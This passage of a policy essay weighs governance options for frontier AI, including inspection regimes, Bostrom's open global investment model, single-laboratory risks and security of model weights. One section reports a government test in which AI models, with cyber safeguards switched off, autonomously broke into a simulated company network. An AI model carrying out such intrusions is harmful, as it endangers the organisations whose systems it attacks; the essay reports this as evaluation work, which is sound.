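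They point out that red lines already have some support. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. Environmental law also offers a precedent for agreeing on general terms first and settling the details later. Governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985, added limits on particular chemicals in the Montreal Protocol two years later, and then tightened them as the science improved.

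A proposal from the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, shows how inspection might work. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could accumulate large amounts of computing power, and restrictions on chip imports would enforce the rule. Sastry and colleagues describe tools that inspectors could use, such as an international register of AI chips and compulsory reports on large training runs.

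Inspection would cover every developer that matters, whereas a foundation controls only itself. It also requires less of governments than a merger does, because companies would keep their businesses. But it still needs the United States and China to take part, and nuclear inspection has had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002. AI may be harder to police, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, and some dangerous specialised models need few chips.

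Supporters of a public laboratory can reply that inspectors need experience training large models. Without it, an agency would depend on the companies to explain what it was inspecting. The Future of Life Institute's proposal partly reflects this view, because it combines the agency with a single shared facility for frontier training. Outside users would access the facility's models under the agency's supervision. The objection that a public laboratory would be a distraction is therefore strong when the laboratory is expensive and only tries to catch up, but much weaker when it develops tests for inspectors.

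Hassabis himself has moved towards oversight, proposing a US-led standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. It would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a government regulator. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), laboratories would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis hoped the body would be working by the end of the year. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reported that it could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. By August, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026), he was using his move away from the day-to-day running of DeepMind to campaign for independent oversight.

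Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, like Hassabis, favour outside testing before release and a body with international reach whose terms the United States would set. This arrangement could be in place much sooner than a treaty. It would not reassure people whose reason for wanting a foundation is what the US government did in June 2026, and a watchdog funded by fees from a handful of companies would be at obvious risk of capture by them.

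### Bostrom's open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to one or more listed companies. Anyone in the world could buy shares, including rival governments, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for each country. Some shares might carry one vote and others ten or a thousand. Those with the most votes could go to founders, or only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government could block unsafe products but would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. The company would spread its data centres over several countries to make seizure harder.

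Bostrom admits that this is close to the status quo and says he does not hold the view with great conviction. He argues that it could work soon because investors already supply the money and company law already exists. Foreign elites who owned part of the leading company would have something to lose from sabotaging it and a little less reason to race against it. Powerful people at home would defend the company's property because they would own part of it too.

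He objects to the international project, not to non-profits as such, and would like charities with a mission to benefit humanity to own a significant share. Governments would have to pay for the project, negotiate for years and overcome the resistance of existing companies. The new organisation would be untested and might move too slowly to compete. Its staff would come from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, which would make it hard to keep out spies. The project also would not by itself make any competitor stop.

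Bostrom also thinks property law is a safer foundation than a treaty, at least in the United States. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, whereas the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, even from foreigners. He recalls that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the war to keep cooperating fully on atomic energy afterwards. Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and the British had to build their own bomb at great expense.

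This is a fair warning to anyone who expects a treaty to bind the United States. But property rights protect an investment, and the foundation's supporters mostly care about access. Although the US government took no one's shares in June 2026, a foreign investor in Anthropic would still have lost the use of Fable 5. Bostrom concedes that the host country might restrict foreign sales in this way.

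Bostrom also argues from fairness, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has an equal amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so if they shared a national AI project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. The coefficient for global wealth is about 0.89, and Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. Open investment would therefore be slightly less unequal than an American national project. The comparison does not count against a foundation, which has no owners and could offer every country access on equal terms.

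One LessWrong reader objected that Bostrom's plan would legitimise a vast windfall for founders and early investors who had increased the danger. The reader had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, so as not to encourage a new laboratory. Bostrom replied that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, but that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people had earned under the existing rules. Another reader observed that investors lose money when they support regulation that lowers the company's value. This seems the more serious problem, because if pension funds, politicians and foreign governments all owned shares in AI companies, many of the people who ought to restrain those companies would lose money by doing so.

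Bostrom's model is much more feasible than a non-profit foundation. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 brought the world somewhat closer to that model, although Anthropic's founders and its trust kept control. The sale raised several hundred times as much as the non-profit LawZero has received from governments and donors.

### The danger of a single laboratory

Merging frontier work into one laboratory would reduce racing but concentrate a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues warn that a CERN for AI could be among the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history. In the worst case, an oppressive or illegitimate government would gain control of the only frontier laboratory. They add that nobody agrees on how to govern such a body, and voting rules are only part of the problem.

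A mistake would also spread further if there were only one frontier laboratory. Competing developers use different methods and have reason to expose each other's failures, and customers can switch between them. If the only laboratory misunderstood a danger, no independent team would have a comparable system to help it notice the mistake. Bengio wanted several laboratories partly for this reason.

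National projects also carry risks. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a project under the US government's direct control could, if careless or insecure, harm national security more than the present arrangement does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that other states would fear such a project and might respond by racing or by threatening conflict. It lists only three alternatives for building AGI (large technology companies, national governments and a US-led project with allies) and omits an independent foundation in a neutral country.

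Defenders of a merger answer that a developer can stop when its systems become frightening only if it has no close competitor. Engineers might also make power harder to abuse. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. They call the idea speculative and note that each party would gain a veto and need to see sensitive details before using it.

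Whether one developer or several would be safer depends on which danger seems worse. Someone who mainly fears that developers will lose control of a very capable system has a good reason to want one cautious laboratory, while someone who mainly fears that a government or a small group will use AI to seize power should want several. Adding a foundation to the existing companies would not allow the pause that a monopoly does, and the foundation would not be much of a check on the others unless it were very good.

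### How a safe haven could become a regulatory haven

Countries that want to host a frontier laboratory will compete for it, as Britain and Austria did for Anthropic. They can offer land, electricity and tax relief, but also weak rules. Switzerland has roughly 0.1 per cent of the world's population, so if a model trained there caused harm spread evenly across the world, the Swiss would bear about a thousandth of it but get nearly all the jobs and tax revenue. Even an honest host can therefore accept more risk than the rest of the world would choose.

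Bostrom mentions that an AI company could list its shares in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimise regulation and disclosure. That example concerns only the sale of shares, but a developer could likewise choose a country for its lighter safety laws.

Countries can partly make up for weak safety enforcement elsewhere by setting conditions for entry to their ports or markets. Many shipowners register their vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, where for a long time some registries enforced safety rules poorly. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships that called at their ports, regardless of flag, and to detain dangerous ones. The EU's AI Act similarly applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU even if the developer is based elsewhere, so a Swiss laboratory that wanted EU customers would have to comply.

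Rules of this kind apply to a model when it goes on the market. They do much less about a developer that uses a dangerous model only internally, or whose model weights are stolen before release. Catching those cases requires inspections during training, and a laboratory with immunity from searches would have to agree to them.

### Guarding the weights

A foundation that kept its weights secret would have to protect them against foreign intelligence agencies. Thieves who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards, however careful the foundation's release policy was. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, set out five levels of security for model weights, each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to resist.

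| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The most capable states' highest-priority operations |

RAND's measures include keeping few copies of the weights, limiting who can access them and screening staff who might steal them. RAND thought that the top level of security was not yet achievable and that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Getting that help would be a problem for an independent foundation, because a small neutral state has a modest intelligence service, and asking a larger country's service for protection would mean letting it see how the laboratory works.

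The attackers are improving as well. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the British institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger defences than earlier ones, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success against a much smaller, weakly defended network.

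The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But that model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. A state agency could afford thousands of attempts and would also have its own people and tools. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weak points first, as long as the US government and the companies that own the models allow it.

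The risk of theft also depends on the number of laboratories. Suppose, for illustration, that four companies each have a 10 per cent chance of having a frontier model stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. Adding a less experienced foundation with a 30 per cent chance raises the total to about 54 per cent. Merging all the work into one laboratory as secure as the companies would cut it to 10 per cent, although thieves would then know which laboratory to target.

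International staffing makes theft harder to prevent. CERN can welcome physicists from rival countries because it has few secrets worth stealing. A frontier AI laboratory that did the same would probably admit some spies, but screening people by nationality would defeat part of the purpose of being international. The immunities that keep the local police out could also slow an investigation into a theft. Publishing the weights would avoid these problems, but it is only suitable for models that are safe for anyone to have.

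### A laboratory that does not race

A non-profit could do safety research and leave building frontier models to others. It would put little pressure on the companies and have fewer model weights to guard, and it could publish most of its results. METR, a Californian non-profit, already tests companies' models for dangerous abilities. LawZero is trying to design a safer kind of AI system.

A non-profit laboratory would depend on AI companies for access to their unreleased systems, where the behaviour that worries people most may appear first, and the companies could withdraw that access after an embarrassing report. A law requiring companies to admit qualified outside researchers would solve much of this problem, as would a standards body that hired the laboratory to do its testing. The laboratory could also supply the skilled testers an inspection agency needs, and work under the agency's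 legal authority so that companies could not shut it out.

Safety research can also speed up the AI race. Researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and the method then helped turn raw language models into products such as ChatGPT. Before publishing a result, a safety laboratory would need to consider whether it mainly helps people control AI or sell it. Some results do both, but an institution without products at least has no financial reason to prefer results that help sell AI.

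A safety laboratory also needs companies to apply its findings to their models. As with LawZero's guardrail, few developers will accept a safeguard that slows their product unless their competitors must accept it too. The laboratory can show that a precaution works and measure how much it slows the product, but requiring every developer to adopt it takes a regulator. For the leading developers, the US and Chinese governments matter more in that role than the Swiss government.
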